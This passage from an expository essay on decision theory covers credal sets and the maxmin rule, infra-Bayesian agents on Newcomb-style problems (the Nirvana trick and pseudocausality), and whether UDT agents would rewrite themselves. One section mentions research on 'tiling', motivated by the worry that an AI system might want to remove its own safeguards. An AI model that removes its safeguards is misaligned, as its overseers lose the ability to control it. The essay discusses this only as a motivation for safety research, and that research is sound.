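They prove that when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the agent in the first game follows the policy that is best in advance, and the agent in the second makes the choice that is best after updating every distribution. Either way, an agent that knows which game it is playing has no reason to change its strategy after the observation. In the second game, the observation may help the bookmaker more than the agent, which is why the agent may prefer not to have it.

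Few agents face a bookmaker, but the two games still help to decide cases. The pattern of disease in the doctor's city existed before she asked for the address and doesn't change with the answer. Her situation therefore resembles the first game, and she should diagnose flu. The second game better fits situations where an opponent can still react to what the agent has seen.

The advance policy and the later choice agree if the credal set is *rectangular*, a condition that the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider formulated in general terms. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines the observation probabilities of one member with updated probabilities taken from any member, possibly a different one for each observation. Even with a rectangular set, a policy that is best in advance may not be best after an observation to which some distributions in the set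 give a probability of zero.

The doctor could make her set rectangular by adding the missing distributions, including one in which everyone in both halves of the city has tuberculosis. The enlarged set would contain every possible distribution of address and disease, so she would toss a coin both before and after learning the address. Her choices would be consistent, but she would no longer be using her knowledge that two thirds of patients have flu.

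### When the best policy ignores information

The doctor's best advance policy ignores the address. Grünwald and Halpern prove that some best policy ignores the observation if, for every probability of the disease that the set allows, the set also contains a distribution with that probability in which the disease and the observation are independent. The observation is useless under such a distribution, so relying on it cannot improve the worst case. The policy is also reliable, because a doctor who always diagnoses flu expects to be wrong a third of the time and will be, whatever the true connection between address and disease.

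An agent that knows more about the connection should not ignore what it sees. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or 3 to reveal a goat. You may then switch to the other closed door. You don't know how the host chooses when doors 2 and 3 both hide goats, so your credal set includes a probability distribution for every way he might choose.

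Always switching wins two times out of three, however the host chooses, and is the best policy in advance even if switching has a small cost. With that cost, ignoring which door the host opened makes you stay with door 1, because each door then has a probability of 1/3. If you instead update every distribution, the probability that the car is behind door 1 could be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the maxmin rule makes you switch only about half the time. Neither method finds the best policy, so an agent has to compare whole policies to find it.

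Pettigrew recommends using a rule for ignorance only once, to choose a prior, and then updating that prior in the ordinary way. This avoids dilation, but he finds the two steps hard to justify together. If the agent applies his version of Hurwicz's rule to its prior and later beliefs as a single choice, the priors it may choose depend on which pieces of evidence it might receive, and it does not know what those are at the start.

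### How this differs from the counterfactual mugging

Both the doctor and the agent in the counterfactual mugging would commit in advance to a policy that they reject after an observation. Huntley and Troffaes (2009), in *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*, call a way of choosing *counterfactual* if it depends on past options the agent did not take or events that did not happen. For example, someone chooses counterfactually if he picks ice cream over cake only because he could have had scones earlier. Huntley and Troffaes note that many rules for imprecise probabilities are counterfactual, but maximising expected utility is not.

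Their result about expected utility applies to ordinary decision trees, in which the payoff at the end of each path depends only on that path. In the counterfactual mugging, the payoff on heads also depends on what the agent would do on tails. That dependence causes the conflict, even though the agent has a single prior and updates it correctly. If Omega paid on heads regardless, the agent would choose not to pay on tails, whether it decided before or after the toss.

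The doctor's conflict has a different cause and would disappear if she had a single prior. Nobody predicts her choices, and the result for a northern patient does not depend on what she would have said about a southern one.

The doctor is also easier to persuade to keep to her plan than an agent asked to pay Omega. An agent that pays knows that it would be $100 richer if it refused. The doctor does not know that tossing a coin would be better for her patient, since that is true only if fewer than half of such patients in the north have flu. Judged in advance, always diagnosing flu is also better than always tossing a coin under every distribution in her set.

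An agent can avoid both conflicts by choosing its whole policy in advance, as UDT recommends, and using the maxmin rule to compare policies. In problems like the doctor's, it then acts as if it had a single prior. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, an earlier version of Grünwald and Halpern's work, shows that the best advance policy is also the best response to one distribution in the credal set. For the doctor, this can be a distribution in which address and disease are independent. But which distribution it is depends on the losses, so the agent may act on a different one when the stakes change, while an agent with an ordinary prior would keep the same probabilities.

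### Is the rule too cautious?

Maximin is often called pessimistic because it prepares the agent for the worst even when the worst is very unlikely. Defenders can reply that the caution comes from the set of distributions. An agent that knows a lot has a small set, and the worst distribution in it may not be very bad. With a probability of rain between 0.4 and 0.7, the grower plants barley, the riskiest of her three original crops. Grünwald and Halpern add that the rule often gives the same answer as expected utility with a *maximum-entropy* prior, which is roughly the most even distribution that fits what the agent knows. Such priors are not usually called pessimistic. The rule also leads to the usual answer in the original Monty Hall problem, which is to switch.

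This reply is only partly right, because the rule still matters once the set is fixed. Someone who judges each bet by its highest expected value, using the same range of 0.4 to 0.6, values a bet on black from urn 2 at $60 and prefers it to a bet on urn 1. We also cannot always tell from people's choices how much of their caution comes from the set rather than the rule. A bettor who allows every q from 0 to 1 and uses Hurwicz's rule, with a weight of 0.4 on the best case, values a bet on either colour from urn 2 at $40, so she ranks the four bets as the maxmin bettor does.

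An agent without a prior also needs a way to choose its set of probabilities. When the grower's lower bound fell from 0.4 to 0.3, she switched from barley to rye. If she cannot justify one exact probability, she may not be able to justify two exact bounds either. Grünwald and Halpern answer that sharp bounds are sometimes natural. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, the host never opens the door with the car. The grower in a new country has no comparable fact from which to set her bounds. The only set she can defend may be the one that contains every distribution, and with that set the rule is as cautious as its critics say.

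How much an agent loses by being this cautious depends on how one measures the loss. Grünwald and Halpern consider an agent that must predict whether an outcome will be 0 or 1, which are equally likely. Wrongly predicting 0 gives a loss of 1, and wrongly predicting 1 gives a loss of 1.4. An agent that ignores its observations always predicts 0 and loses 0.5 on average. Another agent starts with a prior spread evenly over the possible connections between observation and outcome, and updates it on four past cases. If there is no connection, chance patterns in those cases lead this second agent to predict 1 about 35% of the time, so it loses about 0.57 on average. But if the outcome always matches the observation, the second agent predicts perfectly, while the first still loses 0.5.

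Ignoring the observation is therefore better by the worst-case standard, but its regret is much larger in these two cases. Grünwald and Halpern did not know whether this was true in general.

Experience can also help an agent learn which credal sets describe its options. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, each with its own unknown credal set. For certain classes of problem, she proves limits on how far the agent's total reward can fall below what it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets from the start. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and learning that combines credal sets with the maxmin rule, is meant to provide similar guarantees in more general environments.

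## Infra-Bayesian agents on Newcomb-style problems

Worst-case choice over a credal set has two weaknesses. An agent that updates every distribution in its set may abandon a good plan, as the doctor did when she learned her patient's address. An agent that treats the predictor's guess as one more unknown takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because one box might be empty. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to fix both weaknesses. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, published its foundations in 2020. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction, describes it as a framework for studying artificial learning and intelligence that grew out of Kosoy's research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

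### Hypotheses about part of the world

A Bayesian hypothesis about an infinite sequence of bits specifies a probability distribution over the whole sequence. Suppose an agent has noticed only that every second bit is 0. To form a Bayesian hypothesis, it must also assume something about the other bits, such as that each is a fair coin toss. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis doesn't need this extra assumption. It can be the credal set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0, and it is correct if every second bit is 0, whatever produces the others.

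In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy argues that agents need hypotheses that describe the world only partially. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. Because the world contains the agent, none of these hypotheses can describe the world completely, but a partial description can still be correct.

An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many hypotheses, and it gives each of them an ordinary probability. If hypothesis i has the credal set C_i and the probability ζ_i, the agent picks the policy that maximises

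Σ_i ζ_i · min_{P ∈ C_i} E_P[U].

It therefore averages over hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. Suppose the grower is 95% confident that the probability of a wet year lies between 0.4 and 0.7. She gives the other 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a blight that destroys whatever she plants. Every crop has a worst case of 0 under this hypothesis, so it adds nothing to any crop's score. Barley scores 0.95·52 = 49.4 and rye scores 0.95·50 = 47.5, so she plants barley, as she would have without the blight. If she had put all these possibilities into one credal set, every crop would have scored 0 and she would have had no basis for choosing.

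### Updating without abandoning the plan

When the doctor updated each distribution separately, she lost track of two things. One was how probable each distribution had made the observation, and the other was how well her plan would have done for patients from the other half of the city. Kosoy and Appel's update rule preserves both. It turns each distribution into a pair (m, b). Here m gives the probabilities of what may still happen, without scaling them up to add to 1, and b is the expected utility that the agent's plan would have earned in the cases it has now ruled out. The agent picks the action that maximises

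min_{(m, b)} [b + Σ_x m(x)·U(x)],

where x runs over the outcomes that are still possible.

Suppose a correct diagnosis has utility 1 and a wrong one has utility 0. The doctor plans to diagnose flu if her patient lives in the south, but the patient turns out to live in the north. The table shows two extreme distributions from her credal set, with the northern contribution first and b second.

| Diagnosis in the north | All flu in the north, all tuberculosis in the south | All tuberculosis in the north, all flu in the south | Worst case |
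|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 2/3 + 0 | 0 + 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Tuberculosis | 0 + 0 | 1/3 + 2/3 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1/3 + 0 | 1/6 + 2/3 | 1/3 |

None of the other distributions in her set lowers these worst cases, so she diagnoses flu, as she had planned. If flu is the wrong diagnosis for every northern patient, it is right for every southern patient, and b includes that success.

Appel (2020) proves in *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* that, in general, if one way of continuing looks better than another after the update, the policy that contains it also looked better at the start. A UDT agent is consistent in the same way because it never updates. The infra-Bayesian agent does update, but it still counts the value of the other cases after learning about the actual one.

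A drawback of this consistency is that the number b depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done after other observations. Two agents with the same credal set and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs because they want different things. The rule also requires an agent to know its whole policy, including what it would do in situations it never meets. Appel concedes that real agents do not know this and offers the rule as a theoretical ideal.

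### The Nirvana trick

In Newcomb's problem, what is in the box depends on the agent's policy. An ordinary environment responds only to what the agent actually does, so a set of ordinary environments cannot represent the problem directly. Kosoy and Appel instead define a separate environment for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent ever acts against that expectation, it receives an infinite reward, which they call *Nirvana*.

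The agent never collects this reward. It judges a policy by the worst environment, and an environment with any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected utility, so it cannot be the worst. The policy's value therefore depends only on the environments in which the prediction fits the policy.

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
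| Take both boxes | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Without the trick, the two infinite entries would be $0 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing would then guarantee nothing, so the agent would take both boxes.

The same method leads the agent to pay in the counterfactual mugging.

| | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
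| Pay on tails | 0.5·10,000 − 0.5·100 = $4,950 | ∞ | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

Both infinite entries come from tails, which has probability 0.5 and reveals any wrong prediction. The agent still pays after seeing tails. In the environment where Omega expects payment, b is 0.5·10,000 = 5,000 and m gives tails a weight of 0.5, so paying is worth 5,000 − 0.5·100 = 4,950, the same as before the toss.

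The probability of 0.5 comes from the description of the problem, and the trick does not replace it. Suppose the agent does not know that the coin is fair and considers any probability of heads from 0.001 to 0.999 possible. Paying then guarantees an expected value of only 0.001·10,000 − 0.999·100 = −$89.90, so the agent refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent needs no probability for Omega's prediction, but it pays only if its lower bound on the probability of heads is high enough.

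Evidential decision theorists take one box in Newcomb's problem without any such trick, but they do badly in XOR blackmail, a problem that Gelb (2025) works through in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. He writes a letter stating that either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she will not pay. He sends it to her only if it is true.

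An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because her paying would be evidence that the house has no termites. But a policy of paying does not change the chance of termites. It means that she gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites, and her expected loss is 0.99·1,000 + 0.01·1,000,000 = $10,990. If her policy is to refuse, she gets the letter only when there are termites, and her expected loss is $10,000. Under either policy, a blackmailer who predicted it wrongly would sometimes send a letter that her answer made false. These two losses are therefore the worst cases, and an infra-Bayesian agent refuses because that loss is smaller.

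The trick works only for agents that do not randomise. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one box and two would have some chance of contradicting any definite prediction. It would then have a chance of Nirvana in every environment, so randomising would look infinitely good. Appel therefore allows only deterministic policies. An agent can still use a coin or a random number generator, but the device counts as part of the environment, and a predictor may or may not be able to foresee its output.

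### A prediction that nothing tests

Kosoy said on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", giving Newcomb's problem and the counterfactual mugging as examples. The transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor is an exception, which Appel had described the year before. In this problem, the predictor fills the second box if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box after seeing that it is full.

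| Policy | Predictor expects one-boxing on a full box and fills it | Predictor expects two-boxing on a full box and leaves it empty | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the second box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always both boxes | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Always only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the agent would leave the thousand if it saw that the second box was full, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both boxes. She leaves the second box empty, and the agent sees this, takes both, and gets $1,000. Because it never sees a full box, it never contradicts her prediction and never receives the infinite reward. Its policy therefore guarantees no more than the policy of always taking both boxes, so the agent is indifferent between the two policies, although a perfect predictor would give it $1,000,000 for the first and $1,000 for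 the second. UDT compares these two results directly and recommends leaving the thousand.

An infra-Bayesian agent one-boxes again if the predictor has a small chance of error. Suppose the predictor wrongly fills the box, or wrongly leaves it empty, 1% of the time. An agent that leaves the thousand when it sees a full box then has a 1% chance of seeing one even if the predictor expects it to take both, and leaving the thousand would contradict that prediction. This gives the environment infinite value, so the worst case is the one in which the predictor is right about the agent's policy. Each policy therefore guarantees its average earnings against such a predictor, which are $990,010 for leaving the thousand when the box is full and $11,000 for always taking both boxes.

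The size of the error hardly matters as long as it is not zero. With one mistake in a billion rounds, leaving the $1,000 guarantees almost $1 million. With no mistakes, the guarantee drops to $1,000. Nothing in the problem seems to justify so large a jump, and UDT's valuation doesn't have one. The jump comes from the infinite reward, which makes even the smallest chance of a test decisive.

### Pseudocausality

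The perfect transparent problem violates a condition that Appel calls *pseudocausality*. Suppose one policy might lead to a certain distribution of results, and a second policy acts the same way in every situation that has positive probability under that distribution. Pseudocausality requires that the second policy might also lead to that distribution. In other words, what an agent would do in a situation that never arises must not affect what it gets.

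In Gelb's version, a problem is pseudocausal if there is a best policy π* such that any policy whose possible results all fit the actions π* prescribes is also a best policy. In the transparent problem, an agent that always takes both boxes is certain to find the million-dollar box empty and get $1,000. One best policy also takes both boxes when that box is empty, but takes only that box when it is full. The first agent never sees a full box, so its only possible result fits the best policy's actions. But it earns $1,000 where the best policy earns a million, so the condition fails.

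Newcomb's original problem and the counterfactual mugging satisfy the condition even with a perfect predictor. Whatever Omega expects, the agent always has to choose in Newcomb's problem and faces tails half the time in the mugging. Gelb describes a transparent version of Newcomb's problem that also satisfies the condition, in which the predictor leaves the second box empty if and only if she expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is empty and both if it is full. An agent with this policy always finds the box full and gets $1,001,000. If the predictor expected it to take both on seeing an empty box, she would leave the box empty and the agent would prove her wrong, so the trick works.

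Appel describes the difference in terms of what the agent sacrifices. An agent that takes only an empty box makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising. A false prediction puts the agent in that situation, where it can expose the mistake. Leaving the thousand beside a full box makes a good situation worse to bring it about, but a false prediction keeps the agent out of that situation, so it cannot expose the mistake.

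Supporters of infra-Bayesianism can argue that a fair test of a decision theory should not reward or punish what an agent would do in situations that have no chance of occurring. No real predictor is perfect, and the condition excludes few problems with imperfect predictors. But a perfect predictor who fills a transparent box responds only to what the agent would do, as she does in the other problems, so it is hard to call her unfair only when the box is transparent.

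### Three repairs

If the predictor is perfect, the agent can itself introduce the possibility of error. Appel imagines that on each round a coin flip decides whether the agent does what it intends or the opposite. Omega predicts the intention and foresees the coin flip, so on a round when the agent will do the opposite, Omega also reverses what it does with the second box. Suppose Omega wrongly predicts that the agent will intend to take both boxes. Omega would normally leave the second box empty, but on a reversed round it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one. It ends up taking both, but its intention has contradicted the prediction, which is enough for Nirvana.

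Another repair changes the mathematics rather than the agent's actions. Appel allows a situation with zero probability to be possible, as if its probability were infinitesimal, meaning above zero but smaller than any positive real number. Even an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana then gives an environment infinite value. In the environment where Omega expects the agent to take both boxes, an agent that would leave the thousand has an infinitesimal chance of seeing a full box. That environment therefore has infinite value and is no longer the worst.

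Alternatively, the agent can use a *belief function* instead of Nirvana and separate environments. A belief function assigns to each policy the set of results it might lead to. For the transparent problem, it assigns $1 million to every policy that leaves the $1,000 when the other box is full, and $1,000 to the policy of always taking both. Appel calls such hypotheses *acausal* when they need not be pseudocausal, and proves that they can be translated into hypotheses with infinitesimal probabilities and back.

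With acausal hypotheses, an infra-Bayesian agent can match UDT. Appel considers a set S of environments that may respond to the agent's whole policy, and shows that the agent chooses a policy that achieves

max_π inf_{e ∈ S} E_{π·e}[U],

where π·e is the distribution of results when policy π meets environment e, and "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which equals the minimum if S is finite. If S contains a single environment, this is UDT's own rule. The theorem requires that changes to the agent's policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. A repeated Newcomb problem in which Omega fills the box if it expects one-boxing for the next hundred rounds is allowed. One in which Omega requires one-boxing for ever is not.

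The belief function also resolves the five-and-ten problem, because it gives a value for each action that does not depend on a proof about which one the agent will take. But someone has to supply those values. For the transparent problem, the belief function contains the same information as the U(w, π) in UDT's formula, which explains why the answers agree. Appel calls his own analysis "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent starts with the right hypothesis. He is much more interested in whether an agent could learn that hypothesis.

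The framework does not cover every problem that UDT was built for. It assumes that the agent remembers its whole history, so as of 2020 Appel had not yet extended it to the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver passes two identical junctions and cannot tell which one he has reached. The Sleeping Beauty problem raises the same difficulty because Beauty forgets Monday.

### What the agent can learn

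In learning theory, an agent's *regret* is how much worse it does than an agent that knew the right hypothesis from the start. For an infra-Bayesian agent, the comparison is between guarantees. If E_Θ(π)[U] is the lowest expected utility of policy π under hypothesis Θ, the regret of π is

R(π, Θ, U) = max_π* E_Θ(π*)[U] − E_Θ(π)[U].

A collection of hypotheses is *learnable* if some way of choosing policies makes the regret approach zero under every hypothesis as the agent discounts future rewards less and less. This rules out traps, which are mistakes that permanently cost the agent a substantial part of its total reward. Appel proves that if a collection is learnable, an infra-Bayesian agent learns it by following the best policy for a prior over its members. But this result concerns only the limit and does not give the number of rounds the agent needs. The agent must also have a suitable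 hypothesis to begin with.

How much an agent can learn depends on the hypothesis. If an agent is predicting tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, after enough tosses it can do nearly as well as if it had known the bias. If the hypothesis allows a different bias for every toss, watching past tosses does not improve the accuracy the agent can guarantee.

Gelb extends this theory to Newcomb-like problems. The agent plays the same problem over many episodes, and the predictor may expect a different policy in each. Gelb uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of infinite rewards, and the agent minimises its worst-case expected loss. She drops the probability of any course of events in which an action contradicts the prediction, so the remaining probabilities may add up to less than 1. She interprets the missing probability as the probability of a logical contradiction. It adds nothing to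 the loss, so a contradiction counts the same as the best possible result.

This is just enough for the counterfactual mugging. A contradiction is worth $10,000. If Omega expects the agent to refuse but the agent's policy is to pay, the agent gets nothing on heads and a contradiction on tails, for an expected value of 0.5·10,000 = $5,000. That is slightly more than the expected $4,950 when Omega expects payment, so $4,950 is still the worst case, and the agent pays.

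In the noisy transparent problem, a finite reward for contradictions is not enough to make an agent prefer leaving the thousand in a single episode. Gelb's predictor errs only by sometimes filling the box for an agent she expects to take both. Suppose this happens 1% of the time. If the predictor expects two-boxing, an agent that would leave the thousand when the box is full gets $1,000 with probability 0.99 and a contradiction, worth $1,001,000, with probability 0.01. Its expected payoff is $11,000, exactly what an agent that always takes both can guarantee, so the agent has no reason to prefer either policy.

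Repeating the problem breaks the tie, because a contradiction in any episode removes the losses from the whole sequence, and the chance that a wrong prediction goes uncontradicted becomes very small over many episodes. The table gives the worst average loss per episode, on a scale from 0 (winning $1,001,000 every time) to 1 (winning nothing).

| Episodes | Leave the thousand beside a full box | Always take both |
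|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

As the number of episodes grows, the worst-case average loss from leaving the $1,000 falls towards about 0.001, the loss from winning $1,000,000 every time. The smaller the chance of error, the more episodes this takes.

Gelb proves a general theorem of this kind. If a problem is pseudocausal, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee in the repeated game approaches the lowest loss possible in the original problem. Policies that are best for the infra-Bayesian model in the limit of a very patient agent are also best for the original problem. An agent whose hypotheses include the right model of Newcomb's problem must therefore come to take one box to have low regret. Repetition does not help when the predictor is perfect and the boxes are transparent. The agent then learns to expect an empty box, so it can have low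 regret whether or not it would leave the thousand if it saw a full one.

Functional decision theory gives the best answer in all of Gelb's examples, including the one where infra-Bayesianism fails. But Gelb argues that infra-Bayesian decision theory has the advantage of being defined well enough to run as code in an agent that learns from its environment. She supports this with a theorem and worked examples, not with results from running such a program.

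Kosoy's results on imprecise bandits, where an agent chooses among options whose credal sets it doesn't know, hold for a finite number of rounds and not just in the limit. Regret is again the agent's shortfall from a guarantee, here the expected reward it could guarantee if it knew the credal sets. Suppose one option has an expected reward of exactly 0.5 per round, and another's can vary from round to round between 0.4 and 0.7. An agent that knew this could guarantee an expected total of 500 over 1,000 rounds by always choosing the first option. If the other option's expected reward were 0.7 in every round, the agent would miss an expected 200 by ignoring it, but this would not count as regret.

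### An ordinary belief in disguise?

In Newcomb's problem, the Nirvana trick has the same effect as being certain that the predictor is right. An evidential decision theorist who gives a wrong prediction a probability of zero also compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. Some critics think the trick is only a roundabout way of having this certainty, but the two theories differ in the counterfactual mugging. The evidential theorist refuses to pay once she has seen tails, however accurate she thinks Omega is, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent still counts the $5,000 from heads.

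The trick also leaves open how accurate the predictor is. If she fills the opaque box wrongly with probability ε, taking one box is worth 1,000,000(1 − ε) and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000ε. An agent that knows ε uses it like any other probability. An agent that knows only that ε lies between 0 and 0.5 can guarantee an expected $500,000 with one box and $1,000 with both, so it takes one. It would do the same for any upper limit below 0.999. It can therefore one-box while knowing very little about the predictor's accuracy, whereas an expected-utility maximiser must first settle on a figure for ε. It still needs a hypothesis that ties the predictor's expectation to its own policy, which the trick supplies by assumption.

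A related complaint is that Kosoy's theory deals with the statistics of an environment and ignores its inner workings. She replies that infra-Bayesian hypotheses have the same structure as the Newcomb-like problems they represent, so she expects an agent to learn them in far fewer rounds than blind trial and error would take. Faster learning is a good reason to want such hypotheses, but it is not one of her theorems. She grants that the complaint is partly right, since an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn and cannot simply be a set of logical relationships given in advance.

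### Why assume the worst?

The agent does not have to be pessimistic to take one box in Newcomb's problem. One could reverse the trick by making the result of contradicting the predictor infinitely bad and having the agent judge each policy by its best case. One-boxing would then be worth the larger of $1,000,000 and minus infinity, and two-boxing the larger of minus infinity and $1,000, so the agent would still take one box. Kosoy agrees that pessimism is not required here, and she uses the worst case because it provides guarantees. If the agent can learn its hypotheses and the true environment fits one of them, then in the long run the agent gets at least what that hypothesis lets it guarantee.

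Optimism gives no such guarantee. Suppose the grower knows only that the probability of a wet year is between 0.3 and 0.7. In the best case, barley is worth an average of 0.7·100 + 0.3·20 = 76, so an optimist plants it instead of rye, which is worth 50. If the true probability is 0.3, she averages 44, when rye would have given her 50 for certain. Kosoy's argument works for an agent that wants a guarantee, but it does not show that an agent should prefer a guaranteed 50 to a possible average of 76.

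A reader of Gelb's post asked whether infra-Bayesianism was the same as a rule that Halpern and Samantha Leung had already proposed, which minimises the largest regret over a set of weighted distributions. The reply was that infra-Bayesianism applies weights to maximin instead, because minimising regret works badly with learning. If an adversary can choose how the environment behaves, an agent whose actions have lasting effects may need an impossible amount of data to keep its regret low.

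The most common complaint is that the guarantees are too weak to be useful. One reader remarked that in the worst case he might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but he does not choose his policies for that event. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent does not plan for it either, because it has many hypotheses. One of them may limit the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis plans accordingly. In her view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it could never find out.

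The reply depends on how informative the hypotheses are. Suppose half the bits in a sequence come from a fair coin and the rest from a person who seems to choose 1 a little more often than 0. An agent whose only hypothesis leaves this person's choices completely open will never bet on them. Defenders answer that the agent should also have a hypothesis under which such bets make money. It can then bet occasionally and stop if it keeps losing, which earns money if the pattern is real and costs little if it is not. But how often it bets depends on the probability it gives each hypothesis, and the worst-case rule does not determine those probabilities.

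## Keeping a prior without being bound by it

Infra-Bayesian agents still need probabilities for their hypotheses, so even a theory designed for ignorance can leave an agent with a prior it has little reason to trust. UDT binds the agent to its prior permanently. Several researchers have looked for ways to let an agent correct a bad prior and still pay Omega. The difficulty is that a fixed prior has an advantage, since an agent that keeps to it has no reason to rewrite itself.

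### Agents that leave themselves alone

An updateful agent that learns of Omega's game before the toss would give up almost $4,950 to have someone reprogram it to pay on tails, because it expects to refuse otherwise. A UDT agent already pays on tails, so it would gain nothing from being reprogrammed.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove results of this kind in *Understanding Trust*. They say a property *tiles* if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it later. They study tiling for AI safety, because a safeguard is of little use if the AI system has a motive to remove it. Earlier work mostly dealt with agents that reason by proof, for which Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle. The 2025 results are for agents that use probabilities.

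In Demski and colleagues' model, a self-modifying action fixes what the agent will do after certain other observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. They assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, so it can choose the effective policy directly and never strictly prefers to modify itself.

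They find this result unsatisfying, since an agent that settles every action in one calculation has no later decision left to trust. Real agents have to work some things out when they come to them. UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, is closer to this, but it can fail to coordinate with itself and might want to become UDT 1.1 for that reason. The main theorem shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action either, given five assumptions:

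- A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- Self-modification is worth exactly as much as its harmless twin would be if the agent were already going to respond in the new way.
- The agent expects a later action chosen as part of the best pair of actions to be worth at least as much as the best pair it could name now.
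- The later action that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions this leads to.

The first two assumptions imply that self-modification amounts to choosing a pair of actions, one now and one later. The third implies that the agent loses nothing by leaving the later action to a procedure that picks the best pair. The last two imply that the agent already knows it will follow such a procedure, so it has no reason to modify itself to force the later action.

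Demski and colleagues present these results as sketches and criticise the third assumption themselves. That assumption is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The second assumption is also stronger than it looks. Someone who programs a machine to pay Omega may reason much as other people do, while a machine that decides for itself a thousand years later may reason more like other machines. If the payoff depends on what similar reasoners do, deciding now has a different value from deciding later, and the agent may prefer to bind itself.

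Even if all the assumptions hold, the agent judges each modification by its own prior, so an agent with a foolish prior will also see no reason to change.

### Learning with a fixed prior

Keeping a prior fixed does not mean ignoring evidence. In the urn example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with its five red and five white balls, an agent that gives red a probability p scores log₂ p if the next ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white. A UDT agent looks for the policy with the best average score over all 10! orders in which the balls could come out. Half of these orders begin with a red ball, and in 4/9 of that half the second ball is red too. The agent's answer after one red ball therefore contributes

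½ · [4/9 · log₂ p + 5/9 · log₂(1 − p)]

to the average, which is highest when p = 4/9. An updateful agent would discard the orders that begin with white and reach the same answer. The UDT agent keeps them in the sum, but they make no difference, because its answer after a red ball does not affect its score in those orders. With the best policy it scores about −7.98 whatever the order, while an agent that always says 0.5 scores −10.

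Demski and colleagues' variant of the counterfactual mugging shows that an agent can act on evidence from practice tosses while disregarding the result of the real toss. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. Suppose on heads, Omega rewards the agent if it would have paid on tails after seeing the same practice tosses. With the usual payoffs, the agent then pays only if, judging from the practice tosses, it puts the probability of heads above 1/101. If it has seen 100 practice tosses all land tails, it puts that probability at 1/102 and refuses.

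Suppose instead that Omega pays the $10,000 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. If a series of practice tosses has probability r, being willing to pay after it adds $5,000r to the expected value of the agent's policy and costs at most $100r. The agent therefore pays even after 100 tails. UDT learns from evidence as long as its choice after one observation doesn't affect its payoffs after other observations.

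### Paying for ever

That condition can fail permanently. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines that Omega tosses a coin once, gets tails, and then asks the agent for $100 every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent can afford the payments, and it discounts money in week n by a factor of δⁿ, so the totals are finite. By the agent's prior, a plan to pay in week n is worth $4,950δⁿ. This is positive for every n, so UDT never stops paying. After fifty years the agent has paid about $260,000 because of what it would have received if the coin had landed heads, although it has known since the first week that the coin landed tails.

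Demski suspects that many readers who would gladly pay in the first few weeks would feel foolish by the hundredth week. He expects them to feel worse if Omega uses a single binary digit of π instead of the coin. A defender of UDT can answer that this is an ordinary counterfactual mugging with the price and the prize paid in instalments. If the agent should accept the whole bargain at once, it is hard to see why it should stop paying halfway through. The example will therefore mainly trouble readers who already doubt that the heads world should keep its weight.

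### Lizard worlds

A better argument against a fixed prior is that we can only be sure that UDT pays Omega if nothing else in the prior interferes. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a probability of 0.5 to finding itself in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards admire updateful behaviour and reward any agent whose policy is updateful, apart from its response to this incentive. If the reward is worth L, a policy of refusing Omega on Earth is worth 0.5 · L and a policy of paying is worth 0.5 · 4,950. UDT therefore refuses whenever L is more than $4,950. Even if Lizard World had a probability of only one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion would be enough to make UDT refuse.

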